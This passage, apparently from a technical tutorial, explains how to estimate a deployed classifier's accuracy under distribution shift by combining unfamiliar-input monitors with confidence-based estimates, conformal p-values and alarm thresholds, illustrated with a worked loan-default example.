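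Two monitors can catch errors about equally well and have opposite effects on the estimate. In the earlier example, 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.55, and the other 90% have calibrated scores that average 0.90. Out of 10,000 inputs, the model gets 1,350 wrong, 450 of them unfamiliar. One monitor flags the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, and the other flags the 1,000 familiar inputs with the lowest confidence, which we assume averages 0.60.

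| What the monitor flags | Errors among the 1,000 flags | Estimated accuracy on the rest | True accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | 450 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Familiar inputs with low confidence | 400 | 93.9% | 89.4% |

With the support monitor, the estimate for the remaining inputs is exact, even though the monitor misses two thirds of the errors and more than half of its flags fall on correct predictions. The other monitor catches nearly as many errors but leaves an estimate that is 4.4 points too high, slightly worse than the 4.0-point overestimate without any monitor.

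Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong predictions can also require different data. Guérin and colleagues fitted a box monitor after removing the training images that the network had misclassified, 127 out of 50,000 for one network. On average, this raised the share of errors that the monitor caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of its flags that were correct. A support monitor should keep the misclassified reference records, because the calibrator already accounts for those errors.

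This reply leaves Li and colleagues' objection unanswered. If a monitor misses unfamiliar inputs because their features look ordinary, the performance estimate for the unflagged inputs can still be wrong.

### Testing whether a shift could do harm

Ginsberg and colleagues developed a test, the Detectron, that aims to react only to shifts that could make the model fail. The idea is to train new models that perform as well as the original on familiar data but contradict it on production data as often as possible. If this is easy, the training data did not determine the predictions in production. For a binary classifier, the steps are:

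1. Take a window of unlabelled production inputs and give each the opposite label to the original model's prediction.
2. Train a new model of the same type on the labelled training data plus these inputs. With m production inputs, give each a weight of 1 / (m + 1). Contradicting the original on all of them then counts for less than getting one more training record right.
3. Train further models to contradict the original on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with it. Record the share of inputs on which at least one new model disagrees.
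4. Repeat the procedure with held-out familiar inputs in place of the production inputs.
5. Raise an alarm if the disagreement in production is significantly higher than on the familiar inputs.

Suppose the lender uses boosted trees. A new tree can split at age 35 and predict repayment for everyone younger without changing the prediction for any training applicant, so the test finds disagreement on all the 25-year-olds. To contradict the original model on a typical 58-year-old, the tree would have to isolate that person from many training applicants of nearly the same age.

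The test would raise the same alarm in world A, where the original predictions for young applicants are mostly right, and in world B, where they are mostly wrong. It therefore measures only whether harm is possible. The result also depends on the type of model. If the lender uses logistic regression on age alone, any curve that fits the older applicants must keep predicting default for the young ones. The new models could not predict anything else, so the test would raise no alarm even in world B.

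Ginsberg and colleagues report that the Detectron outperformed earlier tests on image and tabular data, particularly with few production inputs, and that it can work with as few as ten. An established alternative, which compares the distributions of softmax outputs, detected several artificial image shifts with about 200 inputs. The Detectron needs no production labels, but it needs the labelled training data and the original training method, and it has to train two sets of models for every window. Its result applies to the whole window and does not measure how much accuracy the model has lost.

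*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) also uses unlabelled batches to look for harmful shift, in this case in networks pretrained on many tables. One of its baselines tests whether the distribution of a network's internal features has changed. The paper notes that this test can pick up shifts that may not affect the labels.

### Splitting a measured drop into its causes

Once some production labels are available, a developer can measure how much each kind of shift contributed to a drop in performance. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the drop into three parts. Write R_ref(x) and R_prod(x) for the chance that the model is wrong about an input x under the reference and production relations between inputs and labels. These can only be compared on inputs that occur in both datasets, so the method defines a shared distribution S that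 concentrates on such inputs:

p_S(x) ∝ p_ref(x) p_prod(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_prod(x))

The rise in the error rate is then the sum of

- E_S[R_ref] − E_ref[R_ref], the effect of more hard but familiar inputs
- E_S[R_prod] − E_S[R_ref], the effect of a changed relation between inputs and labels
- E_prod[R_prod] − E_S[R_prod], the effect of inputs that were rare or absent in the reference data

Suppose a lender has outcomes for a random sample of production applicants, to whom it lent regardless of the model's predictions:

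| Age | Share of reference | Share of production | Share of S | Error rate, reference | Error rate, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 80% | 40% | 67% | 10% | 13% |
| 40 to 50 | 20% | 40% | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| 20 to 30 | 0% | 20% | 0% | – | 45% |

The overall error rate rises from 14.0% to 27.4%. Under S, it is 16.7% with the old error rates and 19.7% with the new ones. So 2.7 points of the 13.4-point rise come from a larger share of hard but familiar applicants, 3.0 from changed labels, and 7.7 from rare or unseen applicants.

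The remedy depends on which part is large. If the first is large, the developer can retrain the model with more weight on the hard groups. If the second is large, the developer needs new labels, or additional inputs that explain the change. If the third is large, the developer should collect examples from the new groups.

The third part includes more than the effect of inputs outside the reference support. Without the young applicants, half of the production applicants would be aged 40 to 50, and the error rate would be 23.0%. The young applicants therefore account for only 4.4 of the 7.7 points. The other 3.3 arise because people aged 40 to 50 are more common in production than in S. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first and third parts can be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest treating them as similar in practice.

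To estimate the parts, the method trains a classifier to separate the two datasets, as PAPE does. With equal numbers of records, it weights each reference record in proportion to h(x) and each production record in proportion to 1 − h(x). Neither factor can exceed 1, whereas PAPE's ratio h(x) / (1 − h(x)) has no upper limit. A 25-year-old with h = 1 gets a weight of zero in S, so the method does not require an estimate of the model's error rate on such applicants under the reference relation. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) offers a more detailed breakdown with confidence intervals but assumes that the two datasets have overlapping support.

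Cai and colleagues give the example of a model trained in West Virginia to predict employment, which is 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland. They designed the method for cases like this, with enough labels from the new population to evaluate a model but not to train one. Even with those labels, error rate estimates for small groups can be imprecise. If the lender has outcomes for 1,000 production applicants, only about 200 are aged 20 to 30, and the standard error of that group's error rate is 3.5 percentage points.

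## Combining input flags with an accuracy estimate

A lender rarely has outcomes for a random sample of its production applicants. Usually it has a confidence-based estimate, which is reliable at best for familiar inputs, and a monitor that flags the others. To combine the two, write f for the flagged share of production inputs, Â for the estimated accuracy on the unflagged ones, and a for the model's accuracy on the flagged ones. If Â is right, then

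overall accuracy = (1 − f) Â + f a

The only missing value is *a*. The lender can assume a value for it, leave it out, bound it, measure it, or decide that the result depends too much on it to report anything.

### Five rules

Suppose the earlier example covers 10,000 loans. The model correctly predicts 90% of the 9,000 familiar loans and 55% of the 1,000 outside the reference support, so its true accuracy is 0.865. Without a monitor, the CBPE estimate is 0.905. Now suppose a perfect monitor flags exactly the 1,000 loans outside the support.

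| Rule | Formula | Result | Assumption about flagged inputs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | (1 − f) Â | 0.81 | a = 0 | New classes, or a cheap audit |
| Exclude them and report coverage | Â, with coverage 1 − f | 0.90 at 90% coverage | None | Somebody else decides the flagged cases |
| Bound their accuracy | (1 − f) Â to (1 − f) Â + f | 0.81 to 0.91 | a is between 0 and 1 | No labels, but a figure for all inputs |
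| Label a sample of them | (1 − f) Â + f × (share correct in the sample) | 0.865 ± 0.01 | The sample is random | Labels are obtainable |
| Withhold the estimate | No figure if f exceeds a limit | None, if the limit is below 10% | None | The bounds are too wide to act on |

Counting flagged loans as wrong gives a deliberate underestimate of accuracy, 5.5 points too low, because the model predicts 550 of them correctly. The rule is exact when the flagged inputs belong to classes the classifier wasn't trained on, such as selfies sent to a food classifier.

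The estimate of 0.90 at 90% coverage is correct for the 9,000 unflagged loans. It suits a lender that sends flagged applications to a loan officer, since the model then decides only the others. But the estimate has to be reported with its coverage, because if half of all applicants were young, the estimate would still be 0.90 and only the coverage would change.

Dropping predictions also tends to make a model look more accurate. Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, predicted the nitrogen oxide emissions of gas turbines. The mean absolute error was 0.202 over all predictions and 0.070 over the 10% with the highest confidence. They could measure this improvement on only one of the 57 turbines, because they had no emissions data for the other 56. For those, they report range and distance flags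 and a trust score.

Bounds require the weakest assumption of any rule that gives a figure for all 10,000 loans. Random variation in the 9,000 unflagged outcomes widens the range by about 0.6 percentage points at each end. A lender that knows something about the flagged group can narrow the range. For example, if it is sure that the model is correct for between 30% and 80% of young applicants, the bounds become 0.84 and 0.89.

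Labelling a sample replaces the assumption with a measurement. If 55 of 100 randomly chosen flagged loans turn out correct, the estimate is 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.865. The standard error is

f × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.1 × 0.050 = 0.005

which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.01. A hundred labels drawn at random from all 10,000 loans, without any confidence-based estimate, would give about ±0.07. Labels are worth more on the flagged loans because CBPE already covers the rest. The number of labels needed for a given precision grows with the square of f: up to 96 for ±0.01 when 10% of inputs are flagged, and up to 864 when 30% are.

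Labels are slow and expensive for this lender because it has to grant loans to 100 young applicants whom the model rejects and wait for the outcomes. It can then add the outcomes to the reference data, and it no longer needs to flag similar applicants.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) also recommend using a small labelled sample to check MOVAL, their label-free estimator for medical images, when a severe shift may have changed how confidence relates to correctness.

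Withholding the estimate makes sense when even the best single guess, the midpoint of the bounds, could be too far off. Here the midpoint is 0.86, and it can be wrong by up to f/2, or five points. A lender that needs to know its accuracy to within three points should report only the flagged share until it has labels.

### When the monitor makes mistakes

All five rules rely on the monitor to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Suppose it catches only 80% of the loans outside the support and also flags 1% of the familiar ones. It then flags 800 + 90 = 890 loans and leaves 9,110, of which 200 are outside the support. If the missed loans are typical of their group, CBPE expects this many correct predictions among the unflagged loans:

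8,910 × 0.90 + 200 × 0.95 = 8,209

The bounds are therefore 0.821 and (8,209 + 890) / 10,000 = 0.910. They still contain the true accuracy, but CBPE estimates that the model is right about 190 of the 200 missed loans, when it is right about only 110. This overestimate raises both bounds by 0.8 percentage points. With correct figures for the unflagged loans, the range would be 0.813 to 0.902, so if the model were wrong about every flagged loan, its accuracy would fall below the estimated lower bound.

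In general, the inflation is

share of all inputs that are outside the support and missed × (C_out − A_out)

which here is 0.02 × 0.40. This is the earlier error formula with the missed share in place of q. The 90 false alarms do no such damage, and only widen the range by 0.9 points.

The other rules have the same problem. Excluding the flagged loans gives an estimate of 0.901 for the remaining 9,110, on which the model's accuracy is 0.892. Labelling flagged loans does not reveal this error, because the missed loans are not among them. Even if the lender labelled all 890, it would estimate an overall accuracy of 0.873, when the true figure is 0.865. To detect the error, the lender also needs labels for many unflagged loans, because 0.9 points is small compared with the sampling error of a few hundred outcomes.

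### Calibrating on the records that remain

The monitor would also flag some reference records, typically in sparse regions of the data. Scores calibrated on all the reference data may not be calibrated on the unflagged part. Suppose 1,000 reference records have a confidence of 0.90 and the model gets 900 of them right. The monitor flags 100 of these records, and the model gets only 70 of those right. Among the other 900, the model gets 830 right, or 92.2%. CBPE would use 0.90 for unflagged production records with that score and underestimate their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

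The lender should therefore run the reference data through the monitor, discard the records it flags, refit the calibrator on the rest and check the result on separate unflagged records. Discarding 1% of the reference data can change the average accuracy of the remainder by at most about one percentage point, and discarding 5% can change it by up to about five. The change among records with the same score can be larger.

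A monitor that flags inputs only by confidence score is an exception. It flags either all or none of the reference records with a given score, so P(correct | s) stays the same for the scores that remain. But it still passes the confident predictions for 25-year-olds.

PAPE should likewise receive only the unflagged records from both datasets. In the earlier example, removing the young applicants raises the reference weights from 0.9 to 1. An average weight well below 1 would then suggest that the monitor had failed to flag a group.

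Removing flagged inputs can also change the mix of predicted classes, which matters if calibration differs between classes. Li and colleagues point out that networks trained on unbalanced classes tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. A single correction for all classes can match the overall accuracy without fixing either problem. MOVAL fits a separate correction for each predicted class. Across three image classification tasks, this reduced the average error of four accuracy estimators from 6.6 to 5.8 points. In a test with only the two rarest of ten classes, the error fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points but was still large.

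### Bounds for recall and precision

The bounds for other metrics depend on what the model predicted for the flagged inputs. Let n₊ be the number of flagged inputs with a positive prediction and n₋ the number with a negative one. With TP, FP and FN as the expected counts on the unflagged inputs, the bounds are

- recall: TP / (TP + FN + n₋) to (TP + n₊) / (TP + n₊ + FN)
- precision: TP / (TP + FP + n₊) to (TP + n₊) / (TP + FP + n₊)

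Recall is lowest when every flagged prediction is wrong and highest when every one is right.

Suppose the 9,000 unflagged loans have expected counts of TP = 7,200, FP = 600, FN = 300 and TN = 900, with repayment as the positive class. Their recall is 0.96. The model predicts default for all 1,000 flagged applicants, so n₋ = 1,000 and n₊ = 0. Recall over all the loans is then between 7,200 / 8,500 ≈ 0.85, if every flagged applicant repays, and 0.96, if none do. Precision is 0.92 in either case, because the model never predicts repayment for a flagged applicant.

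The range for recall on a rarer class can be much wider than f. With default as the positive class, the unflagged loans contain 1,500 expected positives, and the model catches 900 of them. If all the flagged applicants would repay, recall stays at 900 / 1,500 = 0.60. If they would all default, it rises to 1,900 / 2,500 = 0.76, which gives a range of 16 points from a flagged share of 10%.

These ranges also assume the counts on unflagged inputs are correct, but estimators often get those wrong. On the same three image tasks, MOVAL's best combination of scores had an average error of 3.1 points for accuracy, 15.8 for recall and 24.1 for precision. Errors of that size could matter more than the flagged inputs.

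### The distance check on image classifiers

Roschewitz and Glocker were, as far as they know, the first to combine confidence and distance in this way without needing examples of shifted data. They used the rule of counting flagged inputs as wrong. Their "distance check" works as follows:

1. Compute the features of each training image in the last layer before the output.
2. For a new image, find the 25 training images with the nearest features and average the distances to them.
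3. Set the cutoff at the 99th percentile of this average on familiar validation images.
4. Count a production image as correct only if its distance is below the cutoff and its confidence is above ATC's threshold.

The best version uses a separate cutoff for each predicted class, since some classes form tighter clusters than others. Classes with fewer than 20 validation images share a cutoff.

They tested it on 13 image classification tasks, with 18 to 259 networks per task. It reduced error by a median of 30% compared with ATC. The published averages imply a median reduction of about 17% when it used one cutoff for all classes. The reduction was 13% when ATC had separate thresholds and calibration for each class.

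The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points, for some of the tasks. The distance check uses a separate cutoff for each class.

| Familiar data → production data | ATC | ATC with distance check | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → new photographs collected in a similar way | 1.90 | 0.64 | 5.70 |
| ImageNet → sketches | 6.05 | 3.28 | 4.62 |
| Animals → new subtypes of the same classes | 17.98 | 14.45 | 18.95 |
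| Tissue images → another site (PathMNIST) | 2.67 | 1.14 | 9.90 |
| Tissue slides → another staining protocol (Camelyon) | 6.86 | 4.71 | 3.07 |
| Handwritten digits → house numbers | 49.52 | 15.96 | 15.17 |
| Photographs → paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 45.98 | 26.21 | 12.61 |
| Wildlife cameras → cameras elsewhere (WILDS iCam) | 7.15 | 9.13 | 7.72 |

The check helped least on new subtypes of known classes. Across four such tasks, it reduced the error by only 8% to 20%, probably because the new subtypes had features close to those of the old ones.

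On WILDS iCam, the check made the estimate worse. Roschewitz and Glocker blame the cutoffs, which were set using validation images that lack some of the task's 182 animal classes. On PACS, the check cut ATC's error by 43%, but COT's error was half of what remained. They suggest that the check rejects too many images when the shift is extreme, including some that the network still classifies correctly. However, COT's computing time grows with the cube of the number of images. One estimate for a large ImageNet network took over 3,500 seconds, compared with 300 for the distance check.

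### How much of the gain is pessimism

Counting flagged inputs as wrong can only lower an accuracy estimate. Since confidence-based estimators tend to overestimate accuracy after a natural shift, almost any reduction will improve the estimate, provided it isn't too large. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes the same tendency to overestimate for average confidence in radar detection.

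A more accurate estimate is weak evidence that the flags are good, as the loan example shows. ATC estimates an accuracy of 0.910 there, 4.5 points above the true value of 0.865. If the lender flagged 5% of all loans at random and counted them as wrong, the estimate would fall to 0.95 × 0.910 = 0.8645, almost exactly the true value. With a perfect monitor, the estimate is 0.81, which is further from the true value than ATC's estimate without a monitor.

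With perfect flags, counting them as wrong gives an error of q A_out, while CBPE without flags has an error of q (C_out − A_out). The rule therefore improves on CBPE only if

A_out < C_out / 2

If the model's average confidence outside the support is 0.95, its accuracy there must be below 47.5%. This condition is easy to meet in the digit task. A network that guessed at random would classify about 10% of house numbers correctly, so even an estimator that flagged every input and reported zero accuracy could have a smaller error than ATC's 49.5 points.

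The distance check has one advantage over a blanket discount in that its discount grows with the shift. It flags about 1% of familiar images, so it lowers the estimate for them by a point at most. It improved the estimates both for new ImageNet photographs, where ATC was off by only 1.9 points, and for sketches, where ATC was off by 6. No fixed discount would have suited both those photographs and the house numbers.

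It is harder to tell whether the check also picks out the right images. Roschewitz and Glocker tried replacing only the nearest-neighbour distance with the Mahalanobis distance. The nearest-neighbour version did better overall, so the choice of detector matters, but the two may have flagged different numbers of images. They also added the check to an estimator that trains two copies of a network from different random starting points and uses the share of images on which the two agree as its accuracy estimate. The median reduction in error was 13%. That estimator's errors were also large on PACS and the house numbers, so a lower estimate would have helped there too.

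Roschewitz and Glocker don't compare their method with flagging the same number of images at random, which would separate the effect of pessimism from that of detection. Reporting the network's accuracy on the flagged images would also help. They acknowledge that their estimates are conservative by design, and argue that a low estimate that triggers an audit is better than a high one that misleads. That is a fair reason to use the rule as an alarm, but not to treat its output as the best estimate of accuracy.

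Later work may not have taken up the question. Both researchers co-wrote the MOVAL paper, but it lists ATC with the distance check only as a future addition.

### Reweighting by slices

Another way to handle unsupported inputs is to describe the data more coarsely, so that the two datasets overlap again. In *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021), the user writes "slicing functions", yes-or-no questions about each input, such as whether a photograph is blurry or a comment mentions women. Mandoline then estimates the density ratio from the answers alone and uses it to reweight the labelled reference records.

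They illustrate the benefit with two inputs. The first has overlapping bell-shaped distributions in the reference and production data. The second lies between 0 and 1 in the reference data and between −1 and 0 in production, but has no effect on the model's errors. Importance weighting on both inputs gives every reference record a weight of zero, so the estimated accuracy is zero. Weighting on the first input alone gives the correct estimate.

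This works only if the slices capture every relevant difference and each combination of answers that occurs in production also occurs in the reference data. For the lender, the slice "under 35" violates the second condition because it contains no reference records. The slice "under 50" meets that condition, but it treats 25-year-olds like 45-year-olds.

Suppose 20% of the reference applicants are under 50, the model is right about 82% of them, and it is right about 92% of the others. Production has the same mix plus the 10% who are aged 20 to 30, so 28% of production applicants are under 50. The estimate becomes

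0.28 × 0.82 + 0.72 × 0.92 = 0.892

This is closer to 0.865 than CBPE's 0.905, but only because 82% happens to be closer than 95% to the true accuracy on young applicants, 55%. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error that includes a term for relevant differences the slices miss:

∫ |p_prod(h | g) − p_ref(h | g)| p_prod(g)

Here g stands for the slices and h for any other relevant variables, in this case age within the slice. The integral is over all values of both. For the lender it equals 0.20, so the guarantee allows an error of up to 20 points even with unlimited data. Flagging the young applicants and bounding their accuracy leaves a range of only 10 points.

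Mandoline does well where the property that differs between the datasets is known and appears in both. In one test, the share of blurry portraits rose from 1% to 30%. The accuracy estimates for a network that classified the portraits by sex were off by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.53 for the best importance weighting on the network's features and 1.74 for assuming no change. In another test, language models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the production sentences came from a wider range of sources. Slices based on the models' predictions and uncertainty reduced the average estimation error from 6.2 to 3.6 points.

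In their hardest test, the second sentence of each pair always reused words from the first, but in half of the pairs it did not follow from the first. The reference data contained hardly any pairs where the words overlapped but the second sentence did not follow, so Chen and colleagues moved 1% of the production data, with labels, into the reference data. These examples served the same purpose as the lender's 100 labelled loans. With them and increasingly detailed slices, Mandoline's error fell from 16.9 to 5.9 points, and to 0.6 once the researchers added ordinary importance weights as a further slice.

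*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) relaxes a different assumption. It allows the labels and a few input features to shift together, as long as the distribution of the remaining features, given those, stays the same. On natural shifts, its method reduced the estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. But the method also works by reweighting reference records, so it can't account for regions that contain no reference records.

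Importance weighting can also fail inside the support if the recorded inputs are wrong. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, estimated the F1 of a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. When they made less active users more common, importance weighting had an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. They then simulated a failed database join by setting the recorded activity of half the users to zero. The error of importance weighting rose to 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change, because it treated active users with missing records as inactive.

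Zero activity is an ordinary value, so a range check would pass these records. Other faults are easier to catch. For example, if a software update recorded ages in months, a range check would flag every applicant. In either case, the right response is to repair the data and run the model again, but none of the five rules does this.

### The area of applicability

Ecologists who map a quantity such as plant diversity from scattered field samples can similarly exclude places unlike those they sampled. Meyer and Pebesma suggest showing predictions only within the area of applicability, where the cross-validation error should hold on average.

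They compute the area from a dissimilarity index:

1. Scale each input to a standard deviation of 1 and multiply it by its importance in the model.
2. For a new location, find the distance to the nearest training point and divide it by the average distance between training points.
3. Compute the same index for each training point, but measure only to points in other cross-validation groups.
4. Take the largest of these training values, ignoring outliers, as the limit. An outlier is a value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile.

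The third step bases the distance limit on the distances tested in cross-validation, because accurate predictions at a certain distance from the training data justify some trust in the model at that distance, but not beyond it. In one simulated map of Europe, based on 50 samples, the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 in the area within the limit and 0.44 outside it.

A harder test therefore gives a larger area and a higher error. Meyer and Pebesma also simulated 500 samples in 50 tight clusters. When they chose test groups at random, most points had near neighbours from their own cluster in the training data. The cross-validation error was 0.019, but it applied only to a small part of the map, where the true error was 0.022. When they left out whole clusters at a time, the cross-validation error rose to 0.036 and the area became much larger. The true error within that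 larger area was 0.046.

The lender could apply this idea by training a model on applicants over 50 and testing it on those aged 40 to 50, to see how well it predicts up to ten years below its training data. If the errors were acceptable, the lender might accept the full model's predictions for applicants in their thirties, assuming that extrapolation works about as well below 40 as below 50. Applicants aged 20 to 30 would remain outside the area, because no test on the lender's data covers a gap that large and still leaves enough data for training.

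Meyer and Pebesma also propose replacing the single limit with a curve that predicts the error from the dissimilarity index. To fit it, they repeat cross-validation with groups that lie increasingly far apart and record the error at each distance. For the clustered samples, the curve matched the cross-validation errors well, with an R² of 0.83. Across all 972 simulations, however, the predicted errors explained only 21% of the variation in the true errors within the area.

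The distance to the nearest training point does not show whether other training points are nearby. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore count all the training points within the distance limit. In two simulated maps, the true error was above the cross-validation error where there were few such points and well below it where there were many. A curve based on the count explained 74% and 71% of the variation in the true error, compared with 57% and 40% for one based on the dissimilarity index. In a real map of plant species in South America, the western Amazon had low dissimilarity but few similar training points.

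An accuracy estimate for unflagged loans is also an average. If most of the reference applicants are over 55, the estimate may be right for the unflagged group as a whole but too high for applicants in their early forties.

*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes an R package that implements the method, which needs only a measure of each input's importance from the model. The method's limit depends on some arbitrary choices. Meyer and Pebesma note that taking the logarithm of an input does not affect a random forest's predictions but can change the area considerably. A lender that monitored income in euros would flag different applicants from one that monitored its logarithm, even if both used the same model. The simulations also favoured the method, because the simulated quantity was an exact function of the inputs and most errors therefore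 came from gaps in the data. Loan repayment is much noisier, so a larger share of the model's errors would occur well inside the area.

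## Running both monitors in production

A lender that runs an input monitor alongside a performance estimate goes through the same steps for every batch of applications.

### One batch, from arrival to labels

Suppose the lender receives 2,000 applications in March, 200 of them from people aged 20 to 30. The model predicts correctly for 90% of the familiar applicants and 55% of the young ones, though the lender doesn't know the 55% figure.

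1. Check the data. A software fault has entered 15 ages in months. The lender corrects them and runs the model again, so all 2,000 records stay in the batch.
2. Flag unfamiliar inputs. The monitor flags all 200 young applicants and, by mistake, 1% of the other 1,800. That makes 218 flags and leaves 1,782 applicants, a coverage of 89.1%.
3. Estimate accuracy on the rest. CBPE or PAPE, calibrated on reference records that pass the same monitor, gives 90%. Overall accuracy is then between 80.2%, if every flagged prediction is wrong, and 91.1%, if every one is right.
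4. Compare both results with their alarm limits. The estimate is the same as last month's, but the lender expected about 20 flags, so the flag alarm sounds.
5. Choose whom to label. The lender picks 100 flagged and 200 unflagged applicants at random and grants them loans whatever the model predicts. A loan officer decides the other flagged cases.
6. Update the reference data once the outcomes are known, a year later.

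Say the model turns out to be right about 58 of the 100 flagged applicants. The lender can then replace the range for March with a single figure:

0.891 × 0.90 + 0.109 × 0.58 = 0.865

with a margin of about one percentage point. The unflagged sample tests the 90% itself. With 200 outcomes the margin is about four points, so one month's sample reveals only large errors. A year of such samples brings it down to 1.2 points.

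Records should enter the reference data only if they have outcomes and the full 12 months have passed, because defaults show up before successful repayments do. The lender labelled 46% of flagged applicants but only 11% of unflagged applicants. Each unflagged record therefore needs about four times the weight of a flagged one, or the updated reference data will contain too many young people.

About 92 of the new records belong to young applicants, which is enough to estimate the model's accuracy on them to within ten percentage points. Estimating it to within five points takes about 380 records. Until then the lender should keep flagging this group, even though a nearest-neighbour monitor fitted to the new reference data might no longer flag it.

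### When the flags and the estimate disagree

| Number of flags | Estimate for unflagged inputs | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | Steady | No change that is visible without labels | Carry on, and keep labelling a small random sample |
| As expected | Falls | More of the hard but familiar cases | Check the estimate against a labelled sample before retraining |
| Too high | Steady | A new group, or a fault in one column | Look for a fault, then label flagged inputs and report bounds |
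| Too high | Falls | A broad change, or faults in several columns | Send flagged cases to people, repair the data, label both groups |
| Too low | Any | A broken monitor, or unverified records in its reference data | Test the monitor on inputs that it ought to flag |

The first row does not rule out a problem, since concept shift can leave both the flags and the estimate unchanged. In Solozobov's card-fraud experiment, F1 fell as low as 0.008 without any indicator changing. Conversely, when he added noise to three inputs, the input-drift indicator went straight to its worst value, but F1 in that window was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. When indicators conflict, he advises reviewing more cases by hand or getting labels sooner for a sample of recent decisions, without assuming that either indicator is right.

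Solozobov also argues that neither Article 72 of the EU's AI Act nor SR 11-7, guidance that the US Federal Reserve issued in 2011, defines what evidence is adequate before outcomes arrive. Article 72 will require providers of high-risk systems to run post-market monitoring in proportion to the risks, and SR 11-7 asked banks for ongoing validation that includes an analysis of outcomes.

### How many flags should sound an alarm

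If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of familiar inputs, a batch of 2,000 familiar inputs produces 20 flags on average. The standard deviation is

√(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 4.4

so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average sounds at 34 flags. With independent inputs, that happens by chance in about one batch in 400.

If 0.5% of the inputs, ten out of 2,000, lie outside the support and the monitor catches 80% of them, it raises eight correct flags and about 20 false ones, so only 29% of its flags are correct. The expected total of 28 is still below the 34 needed to trigger the alarm, which sounds in only about one such batch in seven. It would sound about half the time if 0.9% of the inputs were outside.

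This is sensitive enough for the accuracy estimate. With a gap of 40 points between confidence and accuracy, ten unfamiliar applicants in 2,000 distort the estimate by at most 0.2 points. The lender should still act on individual flags without an alarm, because each flagged applicant may get a bad decision. It can also pool batches to detect a small group of unfamiliar applicants that keeps appearing. Over six batches, the limit is 153 flags and the expected number with such a group is 167, so the alarm would sound about seven times in eight.

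The performance estimate needs its own alarm threshold. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, points out that with enough data a test will detect any change, however small, while retraining or replacing a model is expensive. He proposes raising an alarm only when quality differs from a target by more than a chosen tolerance (for example, one percentage point from a target of 95%) plus a margin for random variation. The margin also allows for dependence between successive measurements.

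### Conformal p-values

The 1% false flag rate comes from a threshold on the detector's score. A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a rank. The lender fits the detector on some of its reference records, scores n others that it has held out, and computes for each new input x

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as S(x)) / (n + 1)

If only four of the 999 held-out records score higher than an applicant, her p-value is 5/1,000 = 0.005. If a new applicant comes from the same distribution as the held-out records, she is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so her p-value is 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that this holds for any detector. A poor detector gives fewer unfamiliar inputs a low p-value.

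The guarantee is an average over all the held-out samples the lender might have drawn, but the lender has only one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that the p-values can be systematically too low for a user with an unlucky sample. With about 1,000 held-out records and a nominal false flag rate of 1%, the actual rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the actual rate were 1.3%, the alarm at 34 flags would sound in about 7% of clean batches until the lender changed the threshold. With 10,000 records, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 points. Bates and colleagues also give adjusted p-values that are valid for the user's own sample with a chosen probability, though they detect fewer outliers.

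Sharing one held-out sample also makes the p-values dependent, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats as the main difficulty in testing many inputs at once. If the sample happens to contain few high scores, all new applicants look more unusual than they are. With a held-out sample of size n, the correlation between the p-values of any two familiar applicants is only 1/(n + 2), but the effect adds up over a batch. Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values into one test of whether a batch contains any outliers, should give a false alarm 5% of the time. Bates and colleagues show that this rate rises to 20.5% when the batch is three times as large as the held-out sample.

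The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure survives this dependence. It limits the expected share of flags that are wrong, called the false discovery rate, to a target α. The lender sorts the m p-values in a batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ kα / m

and flags the k applicants with the smallest p-values. In one run on the Shuttle dataset, a standard test for anomaly detectors, Hennhöfer and colleagues set the target at 20%. Of the resulting flags 18% were wrong, and the procedure found 99% of the anomalies.

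The procedure needs a large held-out sample. With 2,000 applicants and a target of 10%, flagging eight people requires p-values of 0.0004 or less. With 999 held-out records, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure flags nobody unless at least 20 applicants have that value. With 9,999 records, two applicants with the smallest possible p-value are enough.

A fixed false flag rate is usually better for the accuracy estimate, because unflagged inputs from outside the training support harm it more than false flags do. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a lender with too few loan officers to review every flag.

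### Repeated checks and dependent inputs

If one batch in 400 triggers a false alarm, a lender that checks monthly will see one about every 33 years on average. If it checks a new batch of 2,000 every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is about 60%. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) describes two ways to limit false alarms over time. A user who can tolerate occasional false alarms can set the average time between them, while a user for whom even one would be a serious problem can limit the probability that any ever occurs.

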